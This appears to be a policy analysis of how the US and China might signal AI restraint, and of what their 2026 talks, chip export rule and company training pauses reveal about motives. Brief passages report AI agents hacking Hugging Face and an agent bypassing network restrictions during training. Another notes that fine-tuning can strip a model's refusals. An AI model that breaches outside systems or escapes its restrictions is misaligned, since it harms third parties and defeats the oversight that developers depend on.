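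Yoder adds that a state may not know the motive behind a rival's hostile or friendly act. China may want control of the South China Sea for its resources, military value, trade routes or national identity, and Washington would worry much more about some of these than others. A government with hostile aims will claim the motive that alarms its rival least. Nazi Germany presented its early expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. Similarly, a government building huge data centers can say it wants economic growth, and its rival has little way of knowing whether that is the whole reason.

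### Restraint by a state about to win

Reassurance would matter most just before one state gained a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals, at that point, that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest are not at all sure that AI can give any state such an advantage, but a rival that believed it could might start a preventive war. Under the policy they propose, the United States could keep building powerful AI but would promise not to "trample" other countries and try to make that promise believable. They argue that this is in America's own interest if keeping the option of destroying a rival isn't worth the risk of war.

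Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, using the political scientist Kai Quek's classification. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, had applied the same four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), mainly out of concern that governments might misread each other and escalate by accident. The last column of the table gives Patell and Guest's answer to their harder question.

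| Signal | When the state pays | Example | CSET's examples for AI | Could it restrain an aggressive state with a decisive lead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise | Policy statements, votes in international bodies | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Licensing rules for algorithms, test facilities | No |
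| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | Continuing verification, accounting for chips | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by its later conduct | Bomb shelters, which pay off if war comes | Research on making AI models easier to interpret | Yes, if the deposit exceeds the gain |

Building shelters signals a willingness to fight, because a state recovers their cost in a war. Patell and Guest propose the reverse, a deposit that a state would recover by keeping the peace.

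### Why paying in advance proves nothing

In the disarmament example, trust was worth 25 to both states. If it were worth 60 to the greedy state, that state would accept the loss of 40 and also disarm. Trust is likewise worth more to an aggressive state on the verge of a decisive advantage. Any state in that position wants to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one wants this more because it plans to exploit its lead afterwards.

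Suppose that avoiding the war is worth 50 to either kind of state, and that an aggressive state would gain a further 30 by exploiting its lead. A restrained state would give up as much as 50 to make a convincing gesture, and an aggressive state would give up as much as 80. An aggressive state would therefore make any gesture that a restrained state would, so the rival can't use the gesture to tell them apart.

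| What the state does | Result for a restrained state | Result for an aggressive state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays 45 in advance, then does what it prefers | 5 | 35 |
| Accepts a penalty of 40 for exploiting its lead, and keeps its word | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts the same penalty and exploits its lead | 10 | 40 |
| The same, after AI raises the gain from exploitation to 300 | 10 | 310 |

Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. A state that expects to dominate its rivals in three years will happily pay for inspections until then. (Inspections may still be useful for what the inspectors find.)

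A state could instead accept a penalty that applies only if it exploits its rival. In the example, an aggressive state gets 50 if it keeps its word and 40 if it breaks it, so it keeps its word. Both kinds of state would accept such a penalty, so accepting it reveals nothing about motives. The penalty still reassures the rival, because an aggressive state would no longer gain by attacking. Patell and Guest found one case in which the penalty would also reveal motives. An aggressive state would refuse it if it was so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight at once than hold a lead it couldn't use.

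When a leader breaks a public promise, the most obvious penalty is the anger of voters or allies, which scholars call an audience cost. Yoder reports experiments in which this cost was weaker for promises of peace than for threats, or absent. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found audience costs can make such promises credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Allies can punish a state only if it still needs them, and a state with a decisive advantage might not. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being admired and rich to ruling as a tyrant, but they don't think it would be enough.

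### When power and intentions change

A penalty of 40 restrains an aggressive state only while exploitation is worth less than 40. In the last row of the table, AI has raised the gain to 300, so the penalty no longer restrains the state. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem: a signal must convince others of how the state will act after it has become far more powerful, when today's penalties may look trivial.

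The same problem undermines Kydd's opening round. At 20 percent trust, the first round had to be worth at least 40 percent of what came later, or greedy states would fake cooperation. If superintelligence made the later stakes a hundred times larger than anything the two governments bargain over now, no gesture they could make today would be large enough.

Rising powers often have trouble proving that they mean no harm. Mearsheimer discounted China's good behavior while China was weak, and Yoder recalls that other observers did the same in the early 2000s. Washington responded by competing more but did not go to war. In an AI race, China would have the same reason to discount good behavior by an American government that expected to pull far ahead.

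Yoder describes two partial remedies for the state that fears the change. It can impose limited containment however well its rival behaves, so that faking cooperation earns less. In the disarmament example, suppose that containment halves the value of being trusted. The greedy state would gain 30 from being trusted instead of 60, but lose 40 by disarming, so it would refuse. The security seeker would gain 12.5 and lose 10, so it would still disarm. The fearful state can also pull back from a region and see what the rising state does there with fewer constraints. That would be reckless with superintelligence, because the state that pulled back might learn its rival's intentions too late to act on them.

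A state's intentions may also change, even if its signal was sincere. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, because game theorists call a player's hidden motives its type. Jervis made the same point in 1978, writing that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". A president who would never exploit an AI lead may be out of office when the lead arrives. The same president may also think differently once domination is within reach. Since nobody has held that much power before, a rival may well assume the worst.

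Patell and Guest give a simple condition for when this fear leads to war. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. Its rival should refrain from attacking only if

*p* ≤ cost of preventive war / harm from domination

In the example of preventive attack, domination did a state 100 units of harm, war 60 and a secret cyberattack 4. If an attack is certain to succeed, war seems worthwhile to the rival only when the chance that its opponent will change exceeds 60 percent, but sabotage seems worthwhile above 4 percent. Reassurance strong enough to prevent war may therefore be much too weak to prevent sabotage.

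This condition assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its lead, which is true only if the penalty is too small to stop it. A large enough penalty would restrain the next president as well as the one who accepted it, whereas evidence about a president's character loses most of its value when that president leaves office. The type-shift problem is therefore a reason to prefer penalties and physical limits to displays of good intentions.

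### Rules written for the AI

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could combine, since none would be enough alone. One is to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave. Ideally, American AI would then refuse to help anyone attack another country without provocation. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

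A model's specification is weak evidence of intent, because a company can edit it in an afternoon. Public rules for changing it, with audits, would make changes slower and easier to notice. The specification also doesn't guarantee how the model will behave, because training does not reliably make a model follow it and users often find ways around refusals. Anyone who has the model's files can remove its refusals with a little further training.

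A rival would also have to verify that the United States had no secret models that lacked the rule. And a model that refused to attack might still help build a successor that would not refuse. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass the rule on to the next, but warn that a rule nobody can remove is itself dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent. The rule might also have to forbid a great deal of ordinary science that could help make weapons.

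Private companies write these documents, but that may not matter to Beijing. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A company's rules could therefore carry some weight as a national signal. CSET warned in 2023 that companies' interests may differ from their government's, and that foreign officials may misread statements from either. A specification that promised respect for sovereignty would reassure nobody if the president were threatening to dominate the world with the same model.

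### Giving Congress a veto

Patell and Guest's proposals for war powers address changes of president more directly, because a law stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. Under American law, a president who uses force without authorization must tell Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Presidents have found ways around these limits. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", and in 2018 government lawyers argued that strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration said it didn't need approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program.

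Congress could require a president to consult it, or even get its consent, before using force against a foreign state. The law would need careful wording to cover AI-run attacks. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week, but an AI-run cyberattack could be over in an hour without involving any soldiers. A president can also keep covert action from most of Congress by notifying only eight of its leaders and repeatedly renewing the secrecy. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline for telling Congress and ending the renewals. None of the three war-powers bills they cite, from 2014, 2021 and 2023, became law.

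A law of this kind would make a surprise attack slower and harder to hide, but not impossible. Congress might approve the attack, or a president might ignore the law, which Chinese officials could reasonably expect given the record. They might find the political fight needed to pass the law more convincing than its text. *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War, proposes that American officials believed a signal when Soviet leaders had made themselves politically vulnerable at home to send it. A president who gave up some authority against the wishes of his own party would meet that condition.

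### Chips in escrow

The stronger proposals would not depend on American politics. In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner meets agreed conditions. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the deposit could be as large as necessary. Patell and Guest see three difficulties.

The depositor must get its property back eventually, or it has no reason to behave. But an aggressive state could wait for the last repayment and attack the next day. Patell and Guest's best answer is to deposit AI chips permanently in a country where the United States has little control, and let American companies use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would reverse the current American policy of extending control over American chips abroad.

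The size of the deposit is harder to settle. It may be politically impossible now to deposit a sum large enough to matter after AI has transformed the economy. Chips might hold their value better than cash, since powerful AI runs on them, although a country with powerful AI could also make many more. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows. They also mention prized historical artifacts, which AI can't make more plentiful.

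The United States might also take its deposit back by force, but it would have to attack the escrow site and its rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Escrow would be more reassuring if the attack depended on the deposited chips. But destroying the chips would not disarm weapons the AI had already designed.

### Weapons that can only defend

Another proposal, which the engineer Eric Drexler made in the 1980s, is to build weapons that work only in response to an attack. Drexler called them active shields. A state could arm itself heavily with them without being able to strike first, which would create the clear difference between offensive and defensive arms that Jervis described and that AI otherwise lacks.

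Rivals would have to be sure that the lock was real and that the United States had no large stock of unlocked weapons. The weapon would also have to detect an attack correctly even when someone was trying to fool it. Its owner might feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. When governments negotiated the conditions for unlocking, each would favor the ones it secretly knew how to fake.

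Simpler limits are harder to fool. A missile that shuts down outside a permitted area only has to detect its location. Patell and Guest give the example of an American nuclear missile that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Such a missile could not be used to start a war with that rival or to retaliate against it. If the whole arsenal worked this way, the United States would give up the threat of retaliation, which Jervis counts as the defensive side of nuclear weapons. Location limits would suit drones or interceptors better.

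The last speculative proposal would punish an attack automatically, for example by cutting the power to American military data centers after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a milder version, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A president could not talk his way out of an automatic penalty, but an enemy who forged evidence of an American attack could use the penalty to cripple the United States. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they don't claim that it should.

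### Why a rival's doubts help

Patell and Guest acknowledge that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But real governments may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy them. Each doubt lowers the danger that a rival sees, so less restraint is needed to reassure it.

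Suppose a rival thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one. Without reassurance, the rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a dominant United States would exploit it. The restraint measures lower that estimate to 25 percent. The table shows the product of these probabilities with and without the measures, alongside the earlier thresholds of 60 percent for war and 4 percent for secret sabotage.

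| What the rival believes | Restraint measures | Chance of being dominated, as the rival sees it | Attacks that seem worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States will certainly gain a decisive advantage | None | 80 percent | War or sabotage |
| The same | In place | 25 percent | Sabotage only |
| It may gain one | None | 10 percent | Sabotage only |
| It may gain one | In place | 3 percent | Neither |

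The same package of measures prevents a war in one case and sabotage in the other, even though it would not convince anyone that the United States was harmless. Patell and Guest add that the promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs to believe in American restraint only until then.

However, Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules for secret AI weapons might weaken a rival's doubts about the technology by suggesting that such weapons were coming, though they expect the benefits of the secrecy rules to outweigh this risk. In the example, if the rival's estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible rose from 25 to 50 percent because of the announcement, the chance of domination would double to 6 percent and sabotage would seem worthwhile again. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals early would therefore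 do better with general rules, such as a war-powers law that covers every kind of first strike, than with rules that single out new AI weapons.

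## What American and Chinese conduct in 2026 shows about motives

Neither the United States nor China has put chips in escrow or accepted an automatic penalty for attacking the other, so each has to judge the other's motives from more ordinary conduct. In 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, their officials held a first dialogue on AI, Washington tightened its chip controls, and American companies interrupted some of their own training.

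Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* why it matters whether a rival is greedy or insecure. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state. If China and Russia are greedy, the United States should strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear and use economic and political policy to weaken them. An insecure state is a harder case, because the same measures make it less safe and give it a reason to arm. Chip controls make sense against a greedy China, because they slow a state that would use AI to expand, but they would confirm an insecure China's fears.

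Glaser defines a greedy state as one that would expand even if it felt safe, so the best evidence of a rival's motives would come from watching it when it felt safe. Neither government seems to feel safe, but an observer can still ask what the state gave up with each act and whether a greedy state would have done the same. The table shows how much an observer can learn from an act if they start out thinking a rival is equally likely to be greedy or to want only security. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented.

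| What the rival does | Chance that a security seeker would do it | Chance that a greedy state would do it | Observer's new estimate that the rival wants only security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees to a hotline | 95 percent | 90 percent | 51 percent |
| Tightens chip controls | 70 percent | 95 percent | 42 percent |
| Offers no limit on its own AI | 90 percent | 100 percent | 47 percent |
| Offers a verified limit on its own largest training runs | 10 percent | 1 percent | 91 percent |

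If a rival agreed to a hotline, tightened controls and offered no limits on itself, the observer's estimate would end at 41 percent, close to where it began, assuming the three acts are independent evidence. An offer of verified limits would change the estimate far more, because a greedy state would hardly ever make one.

### The September agreements

At their Beijing summit in May, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the officials who negotiate tariffs, led the session (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

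Days later Xi visited Washington. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House's list of results included a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", whatever its abilities.) The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

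These agreements required very little sacrifice, since neither side gave up any computing power or research and either can stop talking when it likes. Even a greedy state would want the incident channel, because an accident could start a war it had not planned, and the dialogue, as a source of intelligence. In July, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported the view of former American officials that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can hope to learn similar things about the United States.

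A nonbinding dialogue is also too small a step to reveal motives, because in Kydd's model a greedy state would fake cooperation when the stakes are this low.

The channel could become more informative if the two governments used it for something embarrassing. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In June, Qi Haotian, who teaches international studies at Peking University, had proposed a narrow design for such a channel in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). Qi wants it to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and to leave blame for later. Each side would send a short standard report giving the time window, the sector affected, its confidence about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and the steps it had taken to contain the problem.

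A government that sent such a report about its own AI would admit a failure and reveal something of what its systems can do. Doing so would put it at a disadvantage, especially if it hoped to surprise its rival. There are many cases to report. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face only two months before the Washington summit.

### The chip rule as protection and as threat

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A state can safely share such methods with a rival, as it can advice on controlling nuclear weapons. He also warned against illusions about the differences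 between the two countries.

Less than a week later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued its rule on remote access to American chips. The announcement by BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Because the announcement names the Treasury, Bessent's own department, Chinese officials cannot easily dismiss the controls as the work of people who opposed the dialogue.

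The rule greatly extends American control. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing time, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. Now even chips already installed in a foreign data center can need new permission if the owner starts renting enough of their capacity to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centers count as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

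The measure can be read as protection because it closes a gap. The United States already restricted sales of its best chips to Chinese companies, but they could get around this by renting the same chips in Malaysia. A security seeker that feared Chinese military AI would want to stop that. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent explained the wider policy in defensive terms. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him saying that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defense is for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". He also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face.

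Chinese officials have good reason to see the rule as a threat. Chinese companies may get a large share of their AI computing by renting it abroad, and the rule lets Washington decide whether they can continue. It applies to nearly every kind of work, and its computing threshold is far below what companies use to train a leading model, so it also catches ordinary commercial projects. If Washington feared only a Chinese superintelligence project, a much higher threshold would have been enough, although a low one makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting up the work. The Vanguard USA reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

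An American lead in AI would be useful for both defense and attack, as the British navy was before 1914. A lead that protected American networks would also let the United States attack Chinese ones.

The United States loses some sales under the rule and strains relations with five friendly governments. But a sacrifice reassures a rival only if a greedy state would be less willing to make it, and a state that wanted to dominate AI would make this one more readily than a frightened state would. The sacrifice shows that Washington takes the rivalry seriously. The timing may be even weaker evidence of its motives, since Morrison Foerster notes that the rule came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handled chips reaching China.

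Washington also still licenses some chip sales to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent saying that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that China can buy, and that Chinese orders have been few. A government determined to cripple Chinese AI would sell nothing, but one that wanted to keep China dependent while earning money from it might sell exactly this chip. China's reluctance to buy is just as hard to interpret, because a state would avoid relying on a supplier that can cut it off whether it is insecure or plans to defy that supplier. Bessent says China is buying little because it is building its own chips, on which he thinks it is probably many years behind.

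Beijing had complained about the combination of talks and controls before the rule appeared. On November 12, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it a contradiction to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The two policies contradict each other only if the controls express hostility, since a frightened state could sincerely want both a hotline and a lead in AI.

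### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made by AI, but his wording left the scope uncertain. In one sentence he said humans were to take part in "any military decisions", which would cover every drone strike. In another he said no *major* operation should begin without a human being involved, a condition a commander could meet with a single order at the start of a war.

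The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. China's account appears in a report by the state news agency Xinhua, which Global Times (2026) relays, and in a foreign ministry statement summarized in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

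| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The September dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | An AI dialogue, first held within the trade consultations |
| Human control | Humans take part in military decisions, and AI does not carry out major operations alone | AI always stays under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
| Rules for AI | Trump says that both leaders want "moderate regulations" | Xi asks for coordination against safety risks, and no specific mechanism follows |

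The accounts don't contradict each other, but they show that either government could easily deny having promised anything specific. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but it is known only from one American official's description.

A government planning aggression would give up nothing by making a loose commitment to human control, because it would also want its weapons to obey. American policy on autonomous weapons already requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, as Qi notes, and China has long called for human control in its position papers. A strict commitment would be harder to accept, because requiring commanders to stop and think would slow their decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American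 think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may simply accept a machine's recommendations. The United States also wants speed. On September 30 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

Congress could make the American promise harder to abandon. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment in military systems, but neither has passed.

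Trump was less consistent about regulation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. Soon afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable regulations, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". On November 20 he spoke of "joint guardrails" and then added that "whoever wins SI wins".

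Trump's remark about trillions of dollars is better evidence of American preferences than the slogan, because it has nothing to do with fear of China. The loss would be just as great if China had stopped racing. A government that reasons this way may prefer racing alone to joint restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma, without wanting to conquer anyone. But Trump was talking about AI regulation in general, and he might judge a halt limited to superintelligence differently, since it would leave most commercial AI alone.

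Trump also told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The remark was meant to reassure, but it makes peace depend on both men staying in power, which is an example of what Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem.

### What Beijing and Chinese scholars say

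Chinese officials talk about AI safety more readily than Trump does. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July, and he called for coordination against AI risks in Shenzhen. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking with Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In late November China and the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, jointly backed stronger international governance of military AI (World Journal, *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*).

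None of these statements includes a call to slow down, and none would require a Chinese laboratory to train a smaller model. Many in Beijing regard American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China also has less reason to pause because it is behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is far behind must fear catastrophe much more than an evenly matched state would have to before it will pause. A peaceful state in second place would probably say the same things as China, so China's silence about a pause is weak evidence of greed.

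Xiao (2025), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the AI rivalry has most of the elements of a security dilemma, as defined by John Herz, the political scientist who named it in 1950. The paper finds no binding treaty on the technology, suspicion on both sides, and protective measures that leave everyone less safe. Xiao accepts that Chinese programs such as Made in China 2025, an industrial plan, alarmed Washington. But the protective measures Xiao describes are American, chiefly investment screening, export controls and blacklists, which China sees as denying it a legitimate right to technological progress. Xiao suggests that each side define the areas where national security rules out cooperation, and then stop enlarging them.

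The November rule did the opposite by extending Washington's controls to remote computing. In Xiao's terms, it was a bad sign whatever the motive, because a rival cannot tell where a boundary that keeps moving will end.

Qi disagrees with this account. He says the rivalry in military AI is more than a security dilemma, because both sides hope to use the technology to change the status quo in their favor. The likely result, he says, is that they "win the race but lose security". If he is right, removing each side's fear would not end the competition, much as Jervis found for the wider Cold War.

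Qi's judgment deserves extra weight because it includes his own country, and a scholar in Beijing would find it easier to say that China is only reacting to American pressure. But it is one scholar's view, and he presents no documents showing what Chinese leaders intend. He also believes that both governments fear losing control of military AI, which he thinks gives them a basis for managing the risks together.

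### When companies hold back

American companies gave up the most through restraint in 2026. OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed on August 31 that the company had stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, covering its most capable models, after an agent bypassed network restrictions during training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

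Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

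These pauses delay companies when leads between American firms can be short, so they are good evidence that some people who build the most advanced AI fear losing control of it. Joint restraint on superintelligence needs that fear on both sides. The pauses do little to show that the United States means no harm, because a government seeking domination would also want its companies to stop when a system disobeyed them.

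Beijing has less reason to treat a company's restraint as the American government's than to treat a company's achievements as American power, as Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo's victories. A government can buy, borrow or commandeer what a company has built, but a company can't promise that its government will hold back. When OpenAI paused, American officials were still saying that the country's laboratories had to stay ahead.

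Other companies could also have carried on. If five American laboratories each independently had a 60 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so was only 8 percent. The pauses were brief. By December the British AI Security Institute was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one OpenAI had shelved. A rival could not have checked from outside that training had stopped.

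Chinese readers had a particular reason to doubt Amodei's essay. In January 2025 he had argued for well-enforced chip controls to keep China from catching up, so they could easily take his call to slow down as a way of protecting a lead, even if he is sincere about the danger.

A law would be different, because it would bind every American company and would be hard to pass. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three men who proposed deterrence by sabotage, warned that people might not keep control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat whose party had just won Congress in the midterm elections, then urged Congress to pause advanced AI development. If Congress passed such a law, or if Trump ordered a pause himself and informed Beijing through the incident channel, Chinese officials could reasonably treat it as national restraint. They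 would still have to worry that Washington might reverse it.

### What the record supports

American conduct in 2026 fits a government that fears China and also wants the profits and influence that come with leading. It doesn't show that Washington would stop if China verifiably stopped, and Trump's remarks about lost value give some reason to doubt that it would. It also doesn't show a plan to dominate China. Either a government with such a plan or a worried one could have taken every step the administration took, though the licensed chip sales and testing exchanges fit a worried government slightly better.

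China's conduct is consistent with a fear of being kept behind. It has agreed to every form of talks it has been offered, but it has given up nothing in its AI programs to prove good faith. No one knows what it would do with a lead, because it hasn't had one. Mearsheimer made the same point about the Chinese navy in 2010.

Taiwan makes motives harder to judge. In Shenzhen, Xi again pressed Trump on the island, which China claims. A government could want AI to help it win a war over Taiwan and also sincerely fear an uncontrolled superintelligence. It would then be greedy about one and a security seeker about the other, a combination Jervis allowed for. Evidence of Chinese ambition towards Taiwan should therefore make Americans more cautious about military AI, but it does not settle whether China would join a halt on superintelligence.

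Some future acts would separate the readings better than anything so far.

| Test | What a security seeker would probably do | What a greedy state would probably do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China accepts verified limits on its largest training runs if the United States eases chip controls | As the United States, take the deal if the checks work | As the United States, keep the controls anyway |
| The United States opens its largest data centers to joint monitoring and asks China to do the same | As China, accept some version that protects its secrets | As China, keep finding objections |
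| A state's own AI causes a serious accident that the rival has not noticed | Report it through the channel | Hide it |
| The two sides list the military decisions that must stay with humans | Apply the list to weapons already in service | Keep the list vague |

A refusal would be weaker evidence of a state's motives than an acceptance, because a security seeker might reject monitoring for fear of spies or doubt that the other side's limits were real.

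Some of these tests could begin soon. UDN reported that the next AI dialogue was due on November 27, but it is unclear whether it took place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such an agreement would at least impose some cost on companies in both countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami, scheduled for December 14 and 15 according to Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026). Their trade truce runs out on January 10. BIS is taking comments on the chip rule until January 19, so Washington could still offer to raise the computing threshold in exchange for something Beijing would find hard to give.
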